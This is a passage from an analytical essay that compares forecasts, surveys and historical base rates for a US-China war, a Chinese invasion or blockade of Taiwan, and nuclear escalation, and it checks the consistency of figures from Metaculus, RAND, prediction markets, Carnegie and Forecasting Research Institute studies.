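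Platforms need a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a naive rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on the correct outcome. Someone who believes an event has an 80 per cent chance would expect to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying so, but 0.8 by claiming to be certain it will happen, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A "proper" rule gives the best expected score to people who report what they believe.

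RAND used the Brier score, RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, in which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, one common version is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster really believes the chance is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f equals q. RAND also compared each person's score with the crowd's, because a good score on an easy question shows little skill.

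It is often easy to score well when forecasting war, because war usually doesn't break out. Metaculus forecasters scored 90.6 on the part of the platform's Taiwan question that covered an invasion before 2025. A perfect score is 100, and someone who always answered 0% would have scored higher than the forecasters did.

### What the forecasters expect

The most direct forecast is *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). In November 2025 it stood at 15 per cent, with 575 forecasters. 80,000 Hours cites a figure of 17 per cent for the same event in June 2023. The yearly risk barely changed between the two dates, going from about 1.6 per cent to 1.8, because the later forecast covered a shorter period. A related question put active warfare between the two countries before 2027 at 2.5 per cent, or a little over 2 per cent a year.

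Questions with lower thresholds get much higher forecasts. On a separate 2021 Metaculus question, 87 forecasters gave a 49 per cent chance that armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050.

Forecasters think an invasion of Taiwan is more likely than a US-China war. In July 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) put the probability of an invasion at 5 per cent before 2026, 20 per cent before 2028, 30 per cent before 2030 and 41 per cent before 2035. These figures imply a risk of about 8 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, falling to between 3 and 4 per cent a year from 2030. The forecasters apparently expected the risk to peak around 2027, the year US officials had mentioned most often. By October 2025, the question had 883 forecasters and the probability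 of an invasion before 2028 had fallen to 12 per cent.

The forecasts for 2035 give a rough idea of how likely an invasion of Taiwan is to bring in the United States. If every US-China war started with such an invasion, dividing the 15 per cent chance of war by the 41 per cent chance of invasion would give a 37 per cent chance that an invasion leads to a US-China war. Some wars would start elsewhere, so the implied chance is lower. The two forecasts are four months apart, but the result is roughly consistent with the divided opinion among Kavanagh's experts.

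Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market that uses play money, follows a Metaculus rule that requires China to deploy 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan, so a blockade without a landing would not qualify. Manifold's probability was 32 per cent, close to Metaculus' July figure. The same page gives an average estimate of 43 per cent from the forecasting group Sentinel, whose members' estimates ranged from 20 to 70 per cent.

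RAND's forecasters were much less worried, at least about the near future. *Forecasted Questions* puts the consensus at a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island of Taiwan between 25 November 2025 and 25 May 2026. An earlier round of the same question, *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2023), ended at 0.33 per cent. The programme has since closed, so it offers no current estimate.

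Polymarket's traders have been more pessimistic than that. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) reports that on 11 April 2026 they put the chance of an invasion at 4 per cent by the end of June, 7 per cent by the end of September and 9 per cent by the end of the year. In May the end-of-year price was 7 per cent.

### Why long horizons and small crowds weaken the numbers

The April price for the end of 2026 works out at about 12 per cent a year. RAND's figure is about 2 per cent a year for a broader event, so both can be right only if the danger rose about sixfold within months. Traders' incentives are a better explanation for at least part of the gap. A trader who was sure in May that China would not invade could pay 93 cents for a "no" share and collect $1 at the end of December, a return of 7.5 per cent, but the money would be tied up for more than seven months and the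 trader would have to trust the platform to pay. Some people, such as those who own shares in Taiwanese companies, may also buy "yes" shares as insurance and willingly pay more than the true odds. Still, 7.5 per cent is a decent return, and traders had put $19.6 million into the market by April. With that much money at stake, I would expect traders to correct a very large error, so some of the gap probably reflects real disagreement.

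The same problem becomes severe when a question takes about a decade to resolve. Suppose a "no" share on a US-China war before 2035 costs 85 cents, nine years before the market resolves. Even if there is no war, the buyer earns only 1.8 per cent a year, and a savings account may pay more. Unless the market pays interest, traders have little reason to correct a price that implies a 15 per cent chance of war, even if the true chance is 5 per cent.

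Inside information may improve market prices shortly before an attack. Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reports that large Polymarket bets on unlikely military events win 52 per cent of the time, and that leaks of classified information may explain it. Bets on unlikely events should win far less often. Leaks cannot help traders forecast decisions that are years away, such as what a Chinese leader will decide in 2034.

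Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, but they wait just as long for their points. Shorter questions don't solve the problem, because wars are so rare. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 1 per cent chance of an attack in the next six months and another always gives 5 per cent. After ten years without an attack, the evidence favours the first by only 2.3 to 1, so the second could still easily be right.

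Small crowds add further errors, and some of Metaculus' numbers contradict each other. In November 2025, 60 forecasters put the chance of a US-China war before 2050 at 15 per cent, the same as the larger crowd on the main question gave for 2035. Together, these figures imply that the years from 2035 to 2050 add no risk. In *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?* (will_aldred, 2024), 22 forecasters put the chance of a war before 2035 at about 5 per cent whether or not Washington makes such a threat. The overall chance should therefore also be about 5 per cent, a third of the figure on the main question. The main question deserves more trust because it has 26 times as many forecasters, but the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on who takes part.

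The blockade forecast warrants the same caution. In October 2025, 88 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale blockade of Taiwan at 40 per cent before 2030 and 70 per cent before 2035. Both figures imply around 12 per cent a year, compared with RAND's 2 per cent for a blockade, invasion or attack. Forecasters may expect the danger to grow after 2026, but it would have to grow very quickly to explain the gap.

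### What US intelligence says about 2027

US intelligence agencies published their latest judgement in the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026. They state that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 (The Week, *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?*), that China has no fixed timeline for unification (Improve the News), and that Beijing prefers to avoid military means (Project Muninn).

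The year 2027 comes from American officials. In 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, then the US commander in the region, warned that the threat of an invasion could materialise within six years. Kavanagh traces the date to Xi's order that his forces be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, which does not necessarily mean he plans to invade.

Other warnings gave dates that have already passed without a war. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists the former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, who warned in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years and in 2023 that it could come within another two. General Mike Minihan told his staff to expect war in 2025. Kavanagh points out that commanders have reasons to exaggerate, since they need money from Congress and want their forces to prepare. A false alarm also harms a commander much less than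 a surprise attack does.

The intelligence agencies have secret sources that survey respondents lack, so their judgement is strong evidence about China's plans in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, and it does not rule out a blockade or a clash at sea. The Week also mentions concerns that the agencies have become too political, and cites a warning that US action in the Middle East could make Xi more likely to attack later this decade or early in the next.

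### Comparing like with like

Only two of these figures give probabilities for roughly the same event and period. TRIP's mean for a US-China war within ten years is 28.67 per cent, and Metaculus' median for one before 2035 is 15 per cent. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, and part may come from TRIP respondents who chose 50 because they didn't know. Without them, TRIP's average could be around 20 per cent. A chance in the high teens over ten years would fit both sources reasonably well.

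In the table, "share" means a share of respondents, which is not a probability.

| Event | Period | Result | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe Taiwan crisis involving the US | 2026 | "Even chance" | Rating scale, Stares | Nov 2025 |
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | Ten years | 70% share | Survey, Aylward and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2025 |
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | Ten years | 65% share | Survey, Aylward and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2024 |
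| Invasion, blockade or attack on main island | Six months | 1% | Average forecast, RAND | Nov 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan | Before 2030 / 2035 | 40% / 70% | Median forecast, casens | Oct 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Five years | 85% share say unlikely | Survey, Kavanagh | Early 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | By end of 2026 | 9% | Market price, Project Muninn | Apr 2026 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | By end of 2026 | 7% | Market price, Polymarket | May 2026 |
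| Invasion of Taiwan | In 2027 | No current plan | US intelligence, The Week | Mar 2026 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | 12% | Median forecast, casens | Oct 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 / 2035 | 30% / 41% | Median forecast, Metaculus | Jul 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 32% | Play-money market, Manifold | May 2025 or later |
| South China Sea clash involving the US | 2026 | "Low" | Rating scale, Stares | Nov 2025 |
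| US-China conflict with 100 deaths | Before 2050 | 49% | Median forecast, Metaculus | Before 2026 |
| US-China conflict over Taiwan | Three years | 41% share say risk is up, 24% down | Survey, Lin and colleagues | Dec 2025 |
| Active US-China warfare | Before 2027 | 2.5% | Median forecast, MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | Nov 2025 |
| US-China war | Ten years | 28.67% | Mean of scholars' estimates, TRIP | Apr–May 2025 |
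| US-China war | Before 2035 | 15% | Median forecast, MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | Nov 2025 |
| US-China war | By 2035 | "Low" | One scholar's judgement, Yan | Jan 2026 |
| World war | Ten years | Over 40% share | Survey, Aylward and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2025 |

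## What past great-power wars suggest about the odds

The historical record provides a separate check on surveys and forecasts, because counting how often great powers have fought lets us estimate the yearly risk of war.

### Two wars a century

80,000 Hours bases its yearly risk of 2 per cent on a count of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. This is a base rate, or how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. A yearly risk of 2 per cent gives the 80 per cent chance of war over 80 years mentioned earlier.

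No world war has broken out since 1945. If the risk of one had stayed the same, there was only about a one-in-five chance of such a long peace. That is some evidence that war has become less likely, but it could also be luck.

The model works only if its list of wars is right, the risk of war stays constant, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the chance of war in another. All three assumptions are doubtful.

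### Which wars count

The figure of two a century comes from the political scientist Jack Levy, who counted only "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. A war between the United States and China would need about 1.75 million battle deaths to qualify, if the threshold applies to their combined population. Levy also compared seven studies of general wars, which found an average of 1.5 a century, although one of them left out the Second World War. At that rate, or 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without a general war rises to 30 per cent.

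The Korean War is hard to classify because American and Chinese troops fought each other, but it was not a general war. Adding it to Levy's ten wars raises the rate to 2.2 per cent a year and shortens the current peace from 81 years to 73, but the chance of a peace that long is still about 20 per cent.

But if Korea counts, so should every other war in which only some of the great powers fought. Between 1816 and 1953 there were at least eight such wars, including the two world wars: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, Russia against Japan in 1904, the First and Second World Wars, and Korea. That is a rate of 5.8 per cent a year, at which the chance of 73 years without another is only about 1.3 per cent. The peace since Korea is therefore much harder to explain as luck, even though counting Korea makes it shorter.

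This calculation exaggerates somewhat, because it ends the count just after a war. There were also more great powers in the 19th century, so more pairs of them could fight. Still, the wider list is closer to what people mean by a US-China war, and small wars can grow. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that, from one year to the next, a conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

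### Constant risk and independent years

The risk of great-power war has varied over time. European powers avoided fighting each other for almost four decades after Napoleon's defeat, then fought four wars between 1853 and 1871. One war can also help cause another. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, generally treat wars as random accidents, but they accept that most of the causes of the Second World War are related to the First.

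If wars come in clusters, long quiet periods are more common than the simple model predicts, so the long peace is weaker evidence of a lasting change.

The chance of war between two particular countries may also fall the longer they go without fighting. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts within a pair follow a power law, which implies such a decline. In the simple model, by contrast, two states that last fought 70 years ago are as likely to fight next year as two that fought last year. A decline would be reassuring for the United States and China, whose last war ended in 1953. However, the study covers conflicts between states in general, and the two countries have had several armed crises since 1953. If those count as conflicts, the gap is much shorter.

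### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that war and other kinds of violence have declined. According to *An End to War?*, from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, Pinker believes the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism have strengthened empathy and self-control at the expense of predation and revenge. His main evidence about war is the peace among great powers since 1945 and the fall in war deaths relative to world population, but he accepts that a war with 100 million deaths remains possible.

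Dividing by population is controversial because, as Clauset (2019) objects in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, it amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. World population has grown so much that almost any series of wars would seem to decline on this measure. The measure makes sense for estimating a person's risk of dying in battle but is a poor guide to whether a war will start.

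Clauset tested whether the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 could have come from a process that never changed. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant risk of a new one starting. The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). Under such a law, most wars are fairly small, a few are enormous, and long runs without an enormous one are normal.

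Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. To test how unusual the later period was, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the starting dates of the real wars but giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

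The 62 per cent figure is the chance of a quiet period anywhere in the record. If large wars had arrived at a constant average rate, the chance of so few between 1940 and 2003 specifically would be only about 15 per cent. It is unclear which figure is the right one to use, because people chose to study those years after seeing how peaceful they were. Clauset's test also covers all wars between states, such as the Iran-Iraq war, so great-power wars could have become rarer while other wars took their place, as Clauset acknowledges.

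Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and similarly concluded that the data don't show whether the risk of major war has changed. Wars with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, so six decades without one is weak evidence that they have become rarer. When they scaled past casualties to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years. If such wars occur at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 per cent with a 93-year average gap and 18 per cent with a 35-year gap.

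The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied to Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). Social Science Space reports that he tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one. According to the Mershon Center, states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but any fall in the deadliness of war was within the normal range of variation.

Other statisticians do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm that looks for breaks without preset dates, and found them around 1910 and 1950 and, less consistently, in the 1830s and 1990s. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. But breaks around 1910 and 1950 could simply mean that the years between them were exceptionally violent, and that war then returned to its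 usual level.

In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that war also fell below its 19th-century level, and that the Correlates of War list hides this. For the 19th century, the list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. So it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars.

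They prefer a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. On this list, about 1.34 wars a year began up to 1950 and 0.8 a year afterwards. The probability of so large a drop by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. For the larger half of the wars, those that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the probability of seeing such a drop by chance is about 3 per cent. They found no good evidence of a drop among the largest quarter.

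This is strong evidence that war in general has become rarer, but a US-China war could easily belong to the largest quarter of wars. Spagat and colleagues point out that large wars are so rare that their test would probably miss a real decline. If wars above the median size had become 30 per cent less frequent, the test would have a less than 50 per cent chance of detecting the change.

The peace may have to last a long time to settle the argument. Under the 2 per cent model, the chance of an unbroken peace falls below 5 per cent, a common standard for ruling out luck, after 148 years, in 2093. Braumoeller gave a similar figure, 150 years, in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*. Clauset's test would take about another century after 2003 if large wars continue at their post-war rate, and only a few decades less if there are none. With the wider list of great-power wars, however,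 the peace since 1953 passed the 5 per cent mark around 2003, so much of the dispute is about which wars to count.

### Why great powers might fight less

A decline is easier to believe if there is a good explanation for it. Nuclear deterrence is the best candidate, because nuclear weapons appeared at the right time and both the United States and China have them. They make a full-scale war too destructive for either side to win in any useful sense. But they do not prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours notes that some researchers think nuclear weapons make small conflicts more likely, because leaders expect the other side to hold back. Deterrence could also make great-power wars rarer but far more destructive when they happen.

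Countries that trade with each other have more to lose from war, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. But trade was also at a record level shortly before the First World War. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of trade and military disputes, looking only at wars, and found no effect of trade.

The evidence on democracy is stronger. Democracies have almost never fought each other, and the share of countries that are democratic has risen from under 10 per cent in 1945 to about half. The spread of democracy may explain much of the peace in western Europe, but it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight, and it offers no protection against a war with China, which is not a democracy.

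International institutions give governments a place to bargain and a way to organise action against an aggressor. Spagat and colleagues credit UN peacekeeping with reducing violence. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto action by the UN Security Council, so the UN has little power to restrain them.

Spagat and colleagues also argue that the Korean War made leaders more careful. North Korea failed to conquer the South, the American-led forces then failed to conquer the North, and both sides learned how dangerous it was to try to overturn the status quo. Before the war, American planners had given little serious thought to fighting a limited war. This lesson explains a change around 1950 better than trade or democracy does, because those spread gradually. But the war also set off an arms race and came close to nuclear use, and leaders who did not live through it may not have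 learned the lesson.

Most of these protections can also weaken. Clauset mentions alliances that unravel, democracies that become autocracies and trade ties that fray.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Base rates for all great powers don't account for the fact that China has been catching up with the US. In *Destined for War*, the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 of them (75 per cent) ended in war. 80,000 Hours notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect, depending on the data and on what counts as a power transition.

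The 75 per cent figure is the risk over a whole transition, which can last decades. That is equivalent to about 2.7 per cent a year over 50 years, or about 4.5 per cent a year over 30 years.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Allison relied on judgement to decide which rivalries qualified, and a rivalry that ended in a famous war is much easier to notice than one that faded away. If he missed eight peaceful transitions, the true rate of war is 12 in 24, or half.

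Some of the cases are also questionable. The Second World War counts as two of the twelve wars, one for the rise of Germany and one for the rise of Japan, although Japan's economy was far smaller than America's. One of the four peaceful cases is Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s, when there was little danger of war. The only other case that began after 1945 is the Cold War, which also ended without a direct war between the rivals. Two cases are too few to show that modern transitions are safe. But all twelve wars began before nuclear deterrence existed, so the 75 per cent rate is a weak guide to the US-China rivalry.

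### The estimate of one in three

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. He means a war that kills at least 1,000 people in battle in a year and has the United States, China, Russia or India on each side.

The historical part comes from one of Clare's earlier calculations, which avoids choosing a winner in the debate about decline. He began with 65 per cent confidence that the risk was still 2 per cent a year, and 35 per cent confidence that it had fallen by four-fifths, to 0.4 per cent. The chance of 77 years of peace is 21 per cent at the higher risk and 73 per cent at the lower one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives the new confidence in the higher risk:

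(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35

Weighting the two possibilities by 35 and 65 per cent gives a 45 per cent chance of a major war by 2100. Clare's figure for 2050 is 22 per cent. The result depends only moderately on the starting guess. Starting with 80 per cent confidence in the higher risk gives 55 per cent by 2100, and starting with 40 per cent gives 35 per cent.

Clare then considers forecasts and the current state of relations between the powers, but gives no formula for getting from 22 per cent to one in three. Part of the increase makes sense because the final estimate includes smaller wars. In June 2023, forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance of a US-Russia war before 2050, a 19 per cent chance of a China-India war before 2035, and a 17 per cent chance of a US-China war before 2035. The chance of at least one of these wars would be 46 per cent if the risks were independent,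 and no more than 20 per cent if the wars could only happen together. One in three is a reasonable figure between the two.

Clare gives little weight to an expert survey that put the chance of a conflict between the United States and China lower, at a median of 10 per cent over 20 years. The organisers did not identify the 50 experts or say exactly what would count as a conflict.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the US-China forecast, however. A one-in-three chance over 27 years is about 1.5 per cent a year for all the great powers together, while the forecast for the United States and China alone was about 1.6 per cent. Both can be right only if the annual risk falls considerably after 2035.

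The record since 1945 suggests that one in three might be too low. Two wars meet Clare's definition: the Korean War and, if India already counted as a great power, the 1962 border war between China and India. Two wars in 81 years would imply about a 49 per cent chance of another in any 27-year period. But both began within 17 years of the end of the Second World War, and there have been none in the 64 years since.

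## From a first clash to nuclear use

There is almost no historical base rate for nuclear use between great powers. The only nuclear attacks were on Japan in 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons. Forecasters usually estimate today's risk by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, as in the earlier example of a US-China war over Taiwan.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that US and Chinese forces clash within five years, a 30 per cent chance that a clash grows into a war, and a 10 per cent chance that such a war leads to nuclear use. The chance of nuclear use by this route is then 0.3 per cent.

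Suppose a forecaster's estimate for each link were a quarter higher, at 12.5, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. Each number is close to the original, but multiplied together they give 0.59 per cent, almost twice the original result. Doubling the estimate for every link would give 2.4 per cent, eight times the original result.

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Leaders who would never consider nuclear weapons in peacetime might do so in the fifth week of a war they were losing, so a forecaster who pictures peacetime will underestimate the last probability. The chain also covers only one route to nuclear use, and a state could use a nuclear weapon soon after the first clash.

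### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that the Washington think tank held in 2024 on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and forecasters with strong records. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

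The researchers published the crises separately under the same title (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025). In one of the China crises, the United States announces a nuclear storage site in Japan, China tests a nuclear weapon, and a Chinese missile then brings down a Japanese airliner near an allied air exercise. In another, China fires cruise missiles at an American-made radar in Taiwan. A third starts with Xi Jinping's sudden death and an apparent power struggle. In the fourth, Japanese and Chinese forces fire on each other near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim.

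Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to cross five thresholds. For China, these were:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. China puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. China uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. China uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each threshold to the next, and they could add jumps, such as a nuclear alert before the extra deaths. A crisis can cross or skip each of the first four thresholds on its way to the fifth, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible routes. The third threshold covered any detonation outside China's territory, so an explosion over the open ocean counted the same as the destruction of a city. Participants generally thought nuclear use was most likely to begin with a test or demonstration.

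Their estimates varied enormously. In one of the China crises, the highest estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack on a US state was about 9 per cent, and the lowest was about 10²⁰ times smaller.

Part of this spread comes from multiplying five probabilities together. A participant who puts all five links at 10 per cent gets a final chance of 1 in 100,000, and one who puts them all at 1 per cent gets 1 in 10 billion. But two people whose final estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁰ must differ by a factor of 10,000 at each link, on average. If both expected the crisis to cross one threshold at a time, one thought each step was about 60 per cent likely and the other about 1 in 15,000.

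It is doubtful that anyone can judge such small chances. Some participants struggled with conditional probability even after practising it, and the Carnegie Endowment researchers accept that the tiniest estimates probably all mean "this won't happen". They therefore excluded the extremes by measuring the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles, but the estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude, so the researchers could not tell whether the China crises were more dangerous than the Russian or North Korean ones.

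Skilled forecasters can disagree widely. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance that a person in London would be killed by a Russian nuclear weapon within the next month. The highest estimate was 0.02 per cent, four million times the lowest.

### What the participants disagreed about

Much of the disagreement was about how a crisis would lead to nuclear use. When participants imagined a crisis that ended in a nuclear attack on a US state, they gave the route they thought most likely an average probability of 70 to 75 per cent. But in every crisis, participants chose at least five different routes as the most likely, so many of them must have been overconfident.

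Participants also disagreed about whether leaders could control a nuclear war. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach a US state. This optimism was least common at the China workshop, which is surprising because participants there generally expected Beijing to avoid risks. Some of them expected the conventional balance to favour China by 2029, so they may have thought that a losing United States would be the side to take nuclear risks.

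Participants also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after a nuclear explosion. Some expected different crises to develop in the same way from then on, because national survival would matter more than whatever had started the fighting. Others thought countries would still take greater risks over some disputes than others. At the China workshop, participants considered a lost war over Taiwan especially dangerous because it could threaten the regime. They were less worried about a succession struggle because they expected Washington to be cautious during one.

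The researchers argue that the uncertainty comes mainly from escalation itself rather than from their method. This is only partly convincing, because two of their choices could have affected the estimates. They set no time limit on the crises, and they admit that making the jumps optional may have pushed participants towards step-by-step escalation. But participants' professional backgrounds did not explain their disagreement, so a different mix of experts would probably not have agreed either.

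Participants agreed much more closely about nuclear alerts. At all three workshops, their estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before the 100-death threshold. Nuclear forces could therefore go on alert while a crisis was still far too small to count as a war.

### The PAX sapiens and Swift Centre network

In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025), twenty experts and forecasters at two workshops put the chance of a US-China nuclear exchange before 2030 at 1.3 per cent. The study is a joint project of PAX sapiens, a foundation that works to prevent catastrophes, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation.

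The precision is somewhat misleading, because Hu and colleagues report only the geometric mean, which gives less weight to high estimates than an ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the geometric mean is 1 per cent and the ordinary mean is 3.7 per cent. If the twenty participants disagreed even roughly as much as those at the Carnegie workshops, the ordinary mean could have been much higher.

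The participants also voted the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific the event that would increase the risk most. They put the chance of an exchange at 3.4 per cent with such a deployment and 1.1 per cent without one. They then estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how likely each was to lead to a deployment.

Hu and colleagues put these answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it. If a user marks one event as having happened, software updates the probabilities of the others. For example, if China takes control of Taiwan, the chance of a US deployment rises to 38 per cent. The chance of a nuclear exchange is 3.4 per cent with a deployment and 1.1 per cent without one, so the overall chance is 0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1, or about 2 per cent.

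| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Chance of US deployment if it happens | Chance of nuclear exchange if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China forces a claimant off a South China Sea outpost | 15% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China-Philippines conflict with at least 100 deaths | 11% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Large military contingency over Taiwan, China gains control | 4% | 38% | 2.0% |
| Large military contingency over Taiwan, China fails to gain control | 7% | 15% | 1.5% |
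| Conflict between the two Koreas with at least 100 deaths | 9.2% | 19% | 1.6% |
| China drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| United States or China resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Conflict between Japan and North Korea or China with at least 100 deaths | 4% | 12% | 1.4% |
| China-India conflict with at least 1,000 deaths | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

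The two Taiwan rows divide an 11 per cent chance of a large cross-strait contingency according to the participants' estimate that China would gain control in 36 per cent of such cases. That chance is well below most of the invasion forecasts for the same period.

### Checking the figures

The law of total probability gives a way to test whether these numbers fit together. The overall chance of an exchange must equal the chance with a deployment and the chance without one, each weighted by how likely that situation is. If d is the probability of a deployment, then:

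1.3 = 3.4d + 1.1(1 − d)

This gives d = 0.2 / 2.3, or about 8.7 per cent. The published figures are rounded, so d could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 per cent.

In their network diagram, Hu and colleagues give lower figures for the chance of a deployment, from 3.9 per cent in the China-India part to 6 per cent in the Taiwan part. This is probably because each part counts only one event and assumes a 3.8 per cent chance of deployment if that event doesn't happen. If 3.8 per cent is the chance when none of the events happens, and each event independently adds its own risk, the total is between 9 and 10 per cent. That is close to 8.7 per cent, so the figures are consistent.

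The check also shows a serious weakness in the network, which leaves the source of about 85 per cent of the risk unexplained. If the United States never deployed nuclear weapons in the region, the risk would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1 per cent, or by about 15 per cent.

Every event in the network also affects the nuclear risk only through a US deployment of nuclear weapons. If China invaded Taiwan and Washington deployed none, the estimated risk of a nuclear exchange would still be 1.1 per cent, the same as in a peaceful year with no deployment. This is hard to believe, since a war over Taiwan could involve American strikes on Chinese bases.

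Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only one path and left out others, including cyber operations, attacks on leaders and failures of early-warning systems. They also treated the events as independent, although a war in Korea might tempt China to move against Taiwan. They advise using the figures to compare paths rather than as standalone estimates.

The gap between 3.4 and 1.1 per cent doesn't show that deployments cause nuclear war. Washington would be more likely to deploy nuclear weapons when relations were already very bad, so a deployment could be a sign of danger even if it had no effect on the risk or helped to deter an attack.

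### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed a larger group for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, or about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year.

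The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar gap in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 3.4 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 1.8 per cent, though only 12 experts answered.

It is unclear which group to trust. Superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on questions that resolve within six months. Experts know more about nuclear forces, but their forecasts can't be scored conclusively. In a 2005 survey, for example, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this was the likely outcome even if the estimate was right, so it doesn't show that the estimate was too high.

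Williams and colleagues also asked about a US-China conflict with more than 500 deaths in a calendar year. Experts put the chance of one before 2030 at 10 per cent, and superforecasters at 6 per cent. If every US-China nuclear exchange began with such a conflict, Hu and colleagues' figure of 1.3 per cent would mean a 13 to 22 per cent chance of the conflict turning nuclear.

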